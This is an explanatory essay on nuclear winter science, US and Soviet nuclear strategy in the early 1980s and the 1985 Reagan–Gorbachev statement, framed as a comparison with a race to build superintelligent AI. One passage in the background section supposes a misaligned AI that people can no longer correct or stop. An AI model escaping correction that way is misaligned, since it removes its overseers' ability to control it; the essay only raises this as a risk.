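# Nuclear winter, the 1985 statement that nuclear war cannot be won, and the comparison with AI

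## Background: nuclear strategy in the early 1980s and the comparison with AI

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkness that would follow a nuclear war if burning cities sent enough smoke high into the atmosphere. A 1983 paper in *Science*, known as TTAPS after its five authors' initials, gave it that name. In November 1985, US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

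One possible explanation for the 1985 statement is that research on nuclear winter showed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, including the attacker, and that the leaders of both superpowers believed it, said so jointly and changed course. If this is what happened, it is a rare case of a scientific argument slowing an arms race, and people who worry about a race between states to build powerful AI would like to know whether it could happen again.

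The account has five links:

1. Smoke from burning cities really would chill the continents for months or longer.
2. The cooling would ruin an attacker even if the victim never fired back, so a surprise attack would defeat itself.
3. Reagan and Gorbachev each came to believe this, and the belief moved them.
4. The joint statement of 1985 grew out of that belief.
5. The statement, or the belief behind it, changed what the two states built, targeted or agreed to.

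Each link can fail separately. The physics could be sound and the strategic argument wrong, for instance if an attacker could spare the cities and so avoid most of the smoke. Either leader could have come to dread nuclear war for reasons unrelated to climate. Von Hippel (2026) recalls in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that Reagan told a radio audience in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won, some twenty months before TTAPS came out. Two leaders can also endorse a statement while their war planners carry on as before. Even if each link had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole account would be true only about one time in three.

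### The basic terms and the two arsenals

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Counterforce means targeting the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

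Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, quantified what it meant to "destroy" the Soviet Union. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, describes a planning paper in which McNamara asked for enough surviving force to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and wreck 50 percent of Soviet industry. He also had his staff study a "full first strike" capability, and concluded that the United States could not get one in the second half of the 1960s.

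The case for leaving both sides vulnerable goes back to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which the historical study *Negotiating Primacy* discusses in detail. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side in a crisis has reason to fear that the other is about to attack, and so has reason to attack first. The two can then end up in a war that neither wanted. Reducing the advantage of striking first makes this less likely. Weapons that can survive an attack help because their owner can wait. Very accurate missiles increase the advantage and so, less obviously, do defences, because a shield that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles that a victim could launch after a successful first strike.

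According to Von Hippel, the United States had about 12,000 strategic warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union had 10,000, "strategic" meaning roughly that they could reach the other's homeland. Including shorter-range weapons, the two arsenals peaked at a combined total of about 60,000 warheads in 1986. The Diplomat's *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (2013) puts the world total that year at almost 64,500. Both totals are estimates, but the two superpowers clearly owned most of the weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that they built about 97 percent of all the warheads ever made. For comparison, the American stockpile in President Truman's last year in office was 720 bombs.

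### Why some planners thought a nuclear war could be fought to advantage

Despite the size of these arsenals, some planners prepared for more than deterrence, partly because missiles had changed. In the 1970s both sides began to fit a single missile with several warheads, each of which could go to a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

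A hypothetical example shows why multiple warheads per missile mattered. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 enemy silos and has none left. With three warheads per missile, it can cover every enemy silo with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Greater accuracy also favors the attacker, because a warhead that lands closer to a silo can destroy it with a smaller explosion. The American weapons on order in the early 1980s, including the land-based MX missile and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, were more accurate than the ones they replaced.

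This danger was greater for the Soviet Union, which kept more of its strategic warheads in silos. According to American estimates for 1980 in *Negotiating Primacy*, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of them on land-based intercontinental missiles and 20 percent on submarines, while the United States had 24 percent on land and 50 percent at sea, where they were hard to find. Yet the public argument in the United States was mostly about the risk that large Soviet missiles might destroy the American silos and leave a president with no useful response.

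The worry about a president with no good options led to the best-known directive of the period, Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which President Jimmy Carter signed on 25 July 1980. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found that nearly all the existing attack options were massive. He argued that if the United States could fight only an all-out "spasm war", such a war became more likely. The reasoning is that an enemy may not find a threat that amounts to suicide credible, and may try something smaller on the assumption that the president will back down.

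PD-59 therefore had two aims that were slightly at odds. The final draft, which Odom and Welch (1980) sent to Brzezinski that May in *Nuclear Employment PD*, was meant to make an adversary recognise that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory". But if deterrence failed, the United States had to be able to fight "successfully", so that the enemy missed its war aims and lost more than it gained. The first response was to be aimed mainly at military forces and command posts. The drafters also wanted what they called "look-shoot-look", in which intelligence systems would find a target, such as an army on the move, the United States would strike it with a nuclear weapon, and the same systems would check the damage and look for the next target.

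William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant and the main drafter, expected such a war to go slowly. Leaders would see how few weapons they had and save them, and "days and weeks will pass as we try to locate worthy targets". Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, backed the directive but thought a nuclear war was unlikely to stay limited. The directive's value depended on a war staying limited, and the two men who did most to shape the text disagreed about how likely that was.

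In October 1981, Reagan replaced PD-59 with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), titled *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. It was blunter than Carter's directive, stating that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if a nuclear attack came. That meant denying Moscow any military gain, whatever the scale of the war, and pushing it to end the war as soon as possible on terms that suited Washington. The directive also called for forces and command systems that could last through a nuclear war "of indefinite duration".

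NSDD-13 ranks Soviet nuclear forces as the first target, followed by the political and military leadership, other military forces, war industry and the wider economy. But it also requires planners to be able to withhold strikes on the leadership and the economy for a long time, which would leave Moscow with cities and factories still to lose and a government able to order a ceasefire. The directive thus treats nuclear war as a very violent negotiation, in which the side with more weapons in reserve has the stronger bargaining position.

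None of this was a plan to start a war, and Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, spent much of 1982 and 1983 saying so. Richard Halloran had reported in the *New York Times* in May 1982 that the Pentagon had drawn up a strategy for a long nuclear war. His article *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) recounts the quarrel that followed. Weinberger argued that any defence secretary who planned not to prevail deserved impeachment, and that the whole point was to show Moscow it could not win. One critic, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw little chance of keeping a nuclear exchange limited and would not have spent much money on preparing for a long one. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that briefing papers for Reagan from February 1982 predicted up to 80 million American losses after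 a Soviet attack, which makes it hard to say what prevailing would have meant.

These directives are also an unreliable guide to what would have happened in a war, because a military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the actual war plan, and Burr concludes that this staff followed presidential guidance loosely at best. Options that supposedly spared cities would have destroyed them. None of the strikes was meaningfully limited, and civilian officials in the Pentagon gained some control over the process only in the mid-1980s. By the time of the Geneva summit, presidential directives had therefore changed the plan very little.

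Burr also notes that Pentagon guidance of 1974 measured the damage from a nuclear strike by blast and left out fire. Analysts had known about fire for decades, and a RAND study of the early 1950s predicted a firestorm out to four miles from a five-megaton bomb. But fire did not count towards the damage that planners had to achieve, so they had no reason to ask where the smoke would go. Nuclear winter challenged their premise that the harm to an attacker came from the enemy's surviving weapons, and that an attacker who destroyed more of the enemy's weapons would therefore suffer less.

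### What the Soviet side believed

McConnell (1985), in *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, describes a widespread Western view that Soviet doctrine still centred on fighting and winning an all-out nuclear war. The study that led to PD-59 described Soviet doctrine in the same way in 1978, and attributed a "concept of victory" to Moscow. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading Soviet expert, was unconvinced. He thought his colleagues were relying too heavily on Soviet military writing, and pointed out that a Soviet analyst who read American military writing would get the same impression of Washington.

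Later evidence mostly supports Shulman. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon-funded study from 1995 based on interviews with former Soviet officers and defence officials. According to the interviews, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that any nuclear use would be catastrophic. In a 1972 command exercise, officers told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens, about a third of the population, and destroy 85 percent of industry. By this Soviet estimate, the attack would more than meet McNamara's standard. When the officers asked Brezhnev to push a button as part of the exercise, he trembled and asked whether it was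 definitely an exercise.

The same people still prepared for nuclear war. Official ideology continued to allow for a Soviet victory. Nearly all the interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, and for years the high command wanted the option of pre-emption, or striking an enemy who is visibly getting ready to launch. American plans included the same option. This is close to the trap Schelling and Halperin had described.

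These interviews call for some caution because they record memories from the last days of the Soviet Union, and retired generals may prefer to remember themselves as level-headed. The Pentagon official who sponsored the study was not persuaded by all of it. But if the interviews are even roughly right, the Soviet command had given up on victory fifteen years before TTAPS because of blast, radiation and retaliation alone. That would weaken the claim about nuclear winter, since a climate model would have had less left to change.

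### The tension of 1983

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Soviet leaders saw a shield that might absorb their retaliation after an American first strike. Von Hippel dates the stalling of the strategic arms talks to Reagan's announcement. In Europe the Soviet Union was already deploying SS-20 missiles, and the United States planned to respond with Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983, despite mass demonstrations described in a Boston Review essay. Since 1981 the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had been to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. When the first American missiles arrived in November, the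 Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. TTAPS appeared a month later.

### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons

Superintelligence means an AI system that exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. A government may want it before its rivals for much the same reasons that governments wanted nuclear weapons, and each may rush and skimp on safety for fear that the other will get there first. But if nobody has solved alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, the state that wins the race may face loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. The damage would reach that state's own people along with everyone else. This is a no-winner argument, which claims that a contest ruins even its winner because the main danger falls on every side. Nuclear winter was an argument of the same kind,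 in which the danger to every side came from smoke.

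## How smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth

Researchers have to estimate in steps what a nuclear war would do to the climate, because no experiment can show it and the two cities that atomic bombs burned in 1945 gave off far too little smoke to have a noticeable effect. They estimate how much would burn, how much soot the fires would give off, how high the soot would rise, how much of it rain would wash out and how much sunlight the rest would block, then put the results into a climate model. Errors in these estimates multiply. If four of the quantities could each be half or double the best guess, the final figure could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best guess to sixteen times it. Most of the forty-year argument over nuclear winter comes from these uncertainties. Researchers broadly agree on what soot does to sunlight, but disagree about how much of it would get high into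 the atmosphere.

### Fire, fuel and soot

A nuclear fireball gives off a pulse of heat that can light paper, curtains and dry wood kilometres away. The blast wave arrives seconds later. It can blow out the flames, but it also breaks gas pipes and leaves smouldering rubble from which larger fires can grow. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the latest American review, concluded that nobody yet understands this interaction well. Researchers mostly estimate the area burned by scaling up from a few cases. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review in which the TTAPS group revised its own theory, allows up to 300 to 500 square kilometres for an average 400-kiloton airburst. Several later studies of smaller weapons assume 13 square kilometres per bomb, based on the area burned at Hiroshima.

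The stock of fuel is easier to estimate, because governments keep statistics on timber and oil. In the 1980s the world sawed about 225 million tonnes of timber a year, and timber stays in a building for roughly 40 years, so Turco and colleagues estimated that the world's buildings contained about 9 billion tonnes. They thought their total for all fuels was probably right to within 50 percent. The share that would burn is much less certain. In their central case, half of the wood, plastic and asphalt in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries burns, with a range from a quarter to three quarters.

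| Fuel | Burned (million tonnes) | Share that becomes soot | Soot (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and lumber | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Oil and oil products | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| Plastics | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,075 | | 105 |

In this central estimate by Turco and colleagues, wood makes up nearly four fifths of the fuel but produces less than two fifths of the soot. Oil, plastics and asphalt burn much dirtier, supplying about 60 percent of the soot from 18 percent of the fuel. This makes oil depots and refineries unusually dangerous targets. As few as 200 sites held two thirds of the world's refining capacity, and the group thought that several hundred small warheads totaling a few megatons could destroy most of the main oil stocks.

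The soot percentages are among the least certain numbers in the table. Small wood fires in the laboratory, with plenty of air, turned at most 0.4 percent of the wood into soot. Larger ones, with about 100 kilograms of wood and a restricted air supply, produced up to 3 percent. The 1 percent in the table is a judgement about which of these a burning city would resemble. *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, part of a 1980s review by the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), acknowledges having few measurements from mass fires, even though whole cities had burned in the Second World War. When all the ranges are combined, the total could be anywhere from 20 million to 290 million tonnes of soot.

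### How high the soot rises and how much of it rains out

How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. Nearly all weather occurs in the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, where rain clears smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot that gets there can stay for years.

A firestorm is the most effective way to lift smoke high into the atmosphere. It is a mass fire in which a single column of hot air rises from the centre and winds blow in along the streets from all sides. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says firestorms are more likely on flat ground, in light wind and where a fire is very intense. The fuel in a large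 modern city could certainly supply enough heat. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* puts the heat from a city centre that burns out in three to six hours at up to 100,000 watts per square metre, and the energy released by fires of this kind at 10 to 100 times what the ground absorbs from the Sun.

Most of the smoke would probably stop short of the stratosphere at first. The plume models that Turco and colleagues relied on put the middle of the smoke at a height of 4 to 6 kilometres, with perhaps 10 percent going straight into the lower stratosphere. The rest would have to rise later, as the soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises and carries the soot with it. Scouras and colleagues report that scientists have observed this with real smoke but still understand it poorly. They also found that the smoke's starting height varied between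 studies about as much as any other number. Early modellers spread the smoke evenly from the ground up to 9 or 11 kilometres, while many later ones started all of it in the upper troposphere, much closer to the stratosphere.

Rain removes some of the smoke. A large fire makes its own cloud, and "black rain" has fallen near some large fires. But droplets form most easily on particles that attract water, and fresh soot repels it. In experiments, 25 to 75 percent of the particles in wood smoke could seed a droplet, compared with about 1 percent of the soot particles from burning kerosene. Soot from crude oil may seed droplets more readily. A very smoky cloud also tends to form huge numbers of tiny droplets, few of which grow heavy enough to fall. In 1983, Turco and colleagues assumed that rain would immediately remove 25 to 50 percent of the soot. For these reasons, they lowered the figure to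 about 20 percent in 1990. The 2025 National Academies committee still lists removal by rain as a major unknown.

### How much sunlight gets through

Winds would carry the smoke across the northern continents within days. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1985 review, includes a simulation of the smoke three days after a war. Very dense patches cover areas of around a million square kilometres, and a thinner but still dark layer covers a fifth of the hemisphere. The TTAPS group expected smoke to spread unevenly over most of the Northern Hemisphere within one to two weeks.

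How dark it gets depends on how much soot lies above each square metre of ground and how strongly each gram absorbs light. Under the Beer-Lambert law, each equal amount of soot removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the share of a direct beam that gets through is e^(−τ). The optical depth, τ, is the mass of soot above a square metre multiplied by the absorption coefficient, in square metres per gram.

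Suppose that 150 million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere:

1. The soot weighs 1.5 × 10^14 grams and the hemisphere covers 2.55 × 10^14 square metres, so there are 0.59 grams above each square metre.
2. With an absorption coefficient of 5 square metres per gram, the optical depth is 0.59 × 5, or about 2.9.
3. e^(−2.9) is about 0.05, so 5 percent of a beam from directly overhead reaches the ground.

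The coefficient comes from laboratory measurements. Turco and colleagues took 7 as the most likely value for soot, with a range of 4 to 10, so 5 is a fairly cautious choice. With a coefficient of 7, only 1.6 percent of the beam gets through. The Research Council's committee used 2, but that figure is for all the smoke, not only the soot, and much of the smoke is oily droplets that absorb little light.

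The 150 million tonnes, however, are a severe case. If rain removes a fifth of the 105 million tonnes in the table, 84 million remain. With the coefficient of 7, the optical depth is then 2.3 and 10 percent of the beam gets through. The calculation also assumes the Sun is directly overhead. When the Sun is 60 degrees from overhead, the beam crosses twice as much soot and the 5 percent falls to 0.3 percent. But gaps in the smoke let in more light than an even layer would.

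Beyond a certain point, more soot hardly matters. Doubling the 150 million tonnes to 300 million cuts the direct sunlight reaching the ground from 5 percent to 0.3 percent, but the ground had already lost nearly all its sunlight. In the Research Council committee's climate calculations, extra smoke also changed little above an optical depth of about 2. The cooling shrank quickly only once the committee's 180 million tonnes of smoke fell to around 40 or 50 million. Sagan's later argument for a threshold depends on this rapid change in cooling at lower amounts of smoke.

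### Why the ground cools

The atmosphere normally lets most sunlight through to the ground and traps some of the heat that the ground gives off. Soot does the opposite, because it absorbs visible light about ten times as strongly as the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. Sunlight therefore heats the smoke several kilometres up, while the ground keeps losing heat. In the Research Council's baseline calculation, the smoky air warmed by about 85°C. The ground would settle at around −18°C under a perfectly even layer of smoke that never cleared, roughly the temperature the Earth would have with no greenhouse effect.

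The actual cooling would be smaller on average, because smoke thins out and the oceans store a lot of heat. Smoke would cool the northern continents by only a few degrees in winter, when they already get little sunlight.

Forest fires give some direct evidence for this step. Turco and colleagues report that smoke from fires in Alberta in 1982 lowered daytime temperatures in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4°C. In September 1987, smoke lay over the Klamath River valley, on the border of Oregon and California, for three weeks. Some days were as much as 20°C colder than normal, while night temperatures hardly changed. The daytime cooling matched the theory's prediction for that kind of smoke. However, these smoke clouds were low and local, so they don't show how long soot would last in the stratosphere.

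### Why a slight dimming matters to harvests

A much smaller amount of soot can still do harm, even though it would not make the day look dark from the ground. Five million tonnes spread over the whole globe come to about 0.01 grams per square metre. With the coefficient of 5, the optical depth is 0.05, so about 95 percent of a vertical beam gets through.

But crops depend on the length of the growing season as well as its average warmth. Suppose a variety of wheat needs 110 days without frost, and a district near the cold edge of its range usually gets 120. If the last spring frost comes a week later and the first autumn frost a week earlier, only 106 days are left and the crop fails. Something like this happened in 1816, after the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. The world cooled by perhaps half a degree on average, yet frost killed crops in New England in the middle of summer and harvests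 failed across western Europe. Cooling also reduces rainfall, because less water evaporates. The loss of a monsoon can ruin a rice harvest where frost is no danger.

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate models with models of crops and fisheries to estimate the effect on food supplies. In the models, 5 million tonnes of soot reduced world calorie production by about 7 percent over the first five years, and 150 million tonnes reduced it by about 90 percent within three to four years. The group estimated that more than five billion people could die in the larger case, counting those whom the remaining food could not feed and assuming that countries stop trading food. The study also assumes the amount of soot, so its results are subject to the uncertainty about how much soot the fires would produce.

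### The studies of 1982 to 1986

Until 1982, research on nuclear war and the atmosphere concentrated on fallout, dust and the ozone layer. That year, Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper about smoke in the journal *Ambio*. They looked mainly at burning forests and calculated how much the smoke would dim sunlight. They did not estimate the change in temperature, but they expected famine and disease among most of the survivors.

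The TTAPS group was already studying dust from nuclear explosions when it added smoke, including smoke from cities. *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) linked three models. One described the war, another tracked the particles as they clumped together and fell, and the last calculated how light and heat moved through a single vertical column of air. The baseline war used 5,000 megatons. About a month later, the simulated land temperature was around −20°C, according to the summary by Scouras and colleagues, and temperatures stayed below normal for 300 days.

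The group calculated in *Nuclear winter* that even 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the explosive power in the two superpowers' arsenals, could bring freezing temperatures on land for months if used on major city centres. Such a small attack could have this effect because the amount of smoke depends on what burns, and many of the 5,000 megatons in the baseline case fell on places with much less fuel than a city.

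The group's model was a single column of air, so it could not combine land and ocean. They ran it separately for an all-land planet and an all-ocean planet, with sunlight at its yearly average, so the coldest figures applied at best to the middle of a continent. In the same year Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, put smoke into a three-dimensional model with real continents and oceans. Their grid was very coarse, with boxes more than a thousand kilometres across, and the smoke could not move. They still found cooling of tens of degrees over the continents and much less over the sea.

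At Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, Michael MacCracken compared a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one. With 207 million tonnes of smoke, the one-dimensional model gave results like those of TTAPS. The two-dimensional model, which included patchy smoke and heat passing from sea to land, gave much less cooling. When he then assumed that the smoke would suppress rain, the cold became somewhat deeper and lasted much longer. In 1984, Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado ran a finer three-dimensional model with nine atmospheric layers and also got less severe cooling than TTAPS.

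The Research Council's committee, which had seen these results, took as its baseline a war of 6,500 megatons that burned about 1,000 urban areas and produced 180 million tonnes of smoke. Averaged over the belt between 30 and 70 degrees north, daylight stayed below the level of a very cloudy day for about two weeks. In the one-dimensional calculations, temperatures reached their lowest point after 10 to 25 days and had recovered halfway after 20 to 75 days. Without dismissing the danger, the committee thought the problem too complex for "detailed quantitative prediction at the present time", and said that the one-dimensional figures were, at most, upper limits for the interiors of continents.

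By 1986, Thompson and Schneider had a three-dimensional model in which winds moved the smoke and rain removed it. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, they described a summer chill that would last for weeks and resemble autumn more than winter, an effect that became known as "nuclear autumn". They gave the worst outcomes in the original theory a vanishingly small probability, but still thought that damage to farming could harm many people far from the war. Their article came out after the Geneva summit of November 1985. Until then, the best-known results available to Reagan and Gorbachev were the harsher ones, along with one cautious American review.

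### The critics and the 1990 revision

Some critics objected to how the theory reached the public, though the scientific objections were more important. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical magazine review, points out that a conference had publicised the idea before the first full scientific paper appeared on 23 December 1983.

The physicist Fred Singer argued that smoke and water vapour from the fires might trap enough heat to offset much of the cooling. Measurements suggest otherwise, because soot absorbs much more visible light than infrared. According to Turco and colleagues, the fires would also add at most a few percent to the water vapour over the hemisphere. However, they found slight warming under very thin soot close to the ground and accepted that early fogs could delay the cold.

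Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, thought that rain might remove most of the smoke and that the estimates were too uncertain to support talk of the end of humanity. Others replied that fresh soot repels water, so rain would remove less of it. That argument is reasonable for oil fires but weaker for burning wood. Teller was right about the uncertainty, at least in the 1983 figures.

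The objection about the oceans succeeded. Other criticisms concerned the fuel in cities, and the group made concessions there too. By 1990 the best estimates for some fuels, including building timber, had dropped to between a third and a half of the earliest ones. But Turco and colleagues raised the share of burned fuel that they assumed would become soot, from about 0.5 percent in 1983 to the 2 percent implied by the table above, and they assumed that rain would remove less of it. Their estimate of the average optical depth from absorption rose from about 1.4 to 2.3.

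Estimates of the cooling changed little between 1983 and 1990 because higher estimates of blocked sunlight and milder climate models roughly cancelled out. The 1990 review estimated average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C on land in the northern middle latitudes, with drops of up to 35°C in some places, compared with an average of 10 to 25°C in 1983. The newest three-dimensional models predicted cooling of about 5°C for an optical depth of 0.3, 13°C for 1 and 22°C for 3. In these July cases, rainfall over land in the same latitudes fell by about 75 percent, and most of the models predicted that the Asian summer monsoon would fail.

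Turco and colleagues concluded that the basic physics had held up. That seems right for the effect of a given amount of soot, on which different models agreed fairly well. The conclusion is less well supported for the theory as a whole, because their estimates of the optical depth ranged from 0.24 to 10.4. The lowest value would cut sunlight by about a third, and the highest would block almost all of it.

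A partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia, while Singer expected it to stay low and wash out quickly. Singer's prediction was closer. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Sagan later admitted his mistake. The episode shows that even an expert could easily misjudge how high smoke would rise, but it does not settle what a burning city would do, because the wells burned as separate fires without the single column of a firestorm.

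### The dispute over a smaller war

Interest faded when the Cold War ended, and Scouras and colleagues found almost no new studies between 1994 and 2006. In 2007, Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the original TTAPS group and their colleagues modeled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons over cities. They assumed that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper troposphere. In their simulations, the land cooled by an average of one to two degrees for several years, and rainfall fell by about 10 percent.

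Researchers also repeated the simulation of a superpower war, with 150 million tonnes of soot. The simulated world cooled by seven to eight degrees for years and was still four degrees colder a decade later. Models from the 1980s could barely represent such a long effect. Newer ones include the upper stratosphere and a full ocean, so they can simulate heated soot continuing to rise and the sea staying cold after the sky clears. The predicted duration is more alarming than it was in 1983, when the forecast was for months of cold.

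The main challenge came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, fire and plume from the same war between India and Pakistan in detail before they calculated the effect on the climate. They used the same climate model as an earlier study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and others, in which the world cooled by 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C at the worst. But so little soot reached the stratosphere in the Los Alamos study that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect". *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that the two groups disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

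Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was unlike the mass fires they expected in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. They objected that the simulation was too short, had too little fuel and too much wind, and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which would push the plume higher. The Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* with new simulations over a range of fuel loads, and pointed out that its surface wind of 2.4 metres per second was too weak to rule out a firestorm. The group agreed that the effect of condensation needed more work.

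A third group, at Livermore, then ran its own version, described in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020). It modelled individual fire plumes with a standard weather model and fed the soot into a global one. Scouras and colleagues report that the soot rose higher than in earlier studies and cooled the climate more than Reisner's group had found, but for a shorter time than Mills's group had found. A contributor to an online discussion, *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, points out that the Livermore group did not estimate how likely firestorms were and that the Los Alamos group studied only small fission bombs.

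The Los Alamos result for 15-kiloton bombs does not settle what warheads of several hundred kilotons would have done to American and Soviet cities in 1985. The dispute over regional war mainly shows where the uncertainty lies. Two teams simulated the same war with the same climate model and reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about the fires.

### What researchers agree on now

The National Academies committee of 2025 reached a similar view in a study ordered by Congress. It described the ability to simulate the climate as "relatively robust", but was much less confident about how attackers would use their weapons, how fires would behave and how societies would respond. The committee did no modelling and put no probability on nuclear winter. It proposed that several research groups run the same cases and compare their results, as climate scientists routinely do for global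 warming. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

The committee also thought that many past studies had imagined wars too large for today's arsenals. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads and the others have 400, 150 and one, on the assumption that a country would use about half its stockpile. Modern cities contain different materials from those of the 1980s, and modern weapons are more accurate and often less powerful. The old figures are therefore a poor forecast for a war now, but these objections apply less to 1985, when the arsenals were far larger.

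Researchers largely agree that tens of millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Northern Hemisphere enough to wreck harvests for years, including in countries that had taken no part in the war. The main research groups also accept that soot that stays lower in the atmosphere would rain out before it did lasting harm. It is still uncertain how much soot a given war would send into the stratosphere. For the large war that people feared in the 1980s, nobody can rule out either a severe nuclear winter or a much milder chill. The first step in the account is therefore plausible enough to have worried a sensible leader, but research has not proved it.

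The UN is now making the next international attempt to narrow the range. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on climate, farming and public health. The UN's last broad study of this kind was in 1988. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted for the panel, including China and eight NATO members, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel's members include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, as New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports. The panel took part in a consultation with governments and experts in New York on 30 April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). Its report is due in 2027,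 according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

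## Why a first strike could defeat the side that launched it

Deterrence had always depended on the victim's surviving weapons. An attacker who could destroy all of them, or frighten the victim out of using them, could apparently avoid retaliation. Carl Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1983/84) that even this attacker would lose. If the attack put enough smoke and dust into the air, the cold would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the victim never fired back. Sagan, a Cornell University astronomer and one of the five TTAPS authors, wrote the article to explain what the group's results meant for nuclear policy.

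### Sagan's argument step by step

Sagan counted about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles in the United States and about 1,400 in the Soviet Union as targets. Each side also had several dozen bomber bases, along with command posts and submarine ports. Since an attacker needs two or three warheads to be fairly sure of destroying each target, a convincing first strike on land targets would take roughly 2,200 to 4,500 warheads.

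He then compared this number with the threshold above which, in his account, the effects of smoke and dust quickly go from minor to severe. He put this threshold "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads, so even the smallest first strike that might work was larger than the top of the range.

Such a strike would also be incomplete. Sagan expected 10 to 40 percent of the victim's silos to survive, together with most of its bombers already in the air and submarines at sea. The victim might use its remaining weapons against cities. A tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal is 500 warheads, which might be enough to cause a nuclear winter if they all fell on cities. This danger depends on what the victim decides, and the attacker can hope to frighten it into surrender by holding weapons in reserve.

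But if the first 2,200 warheads are enough to cause a nuclear winter, the strike is suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". The attacker's victory lasts about ten days, until the wind brings the smoke and dust. A more thorough attack does not help, because every extra warhead adds more smoke and dust.

The argument could deter only leaders who knew about it. Sagan compared the situation to a "Doomsday Machine", the strategist Herman Kahn's term for a device that would automatically destroy everyone, which is useless if the enemy has never heard of it. Scientists in both countries were studying nuclear winter openly, so he expected their leaders to hear of it and a major first strike to become less likely. Fear of a first strike had driven much of the arms race, so he also hoped that less fear might reduce the pressure to build weapons.

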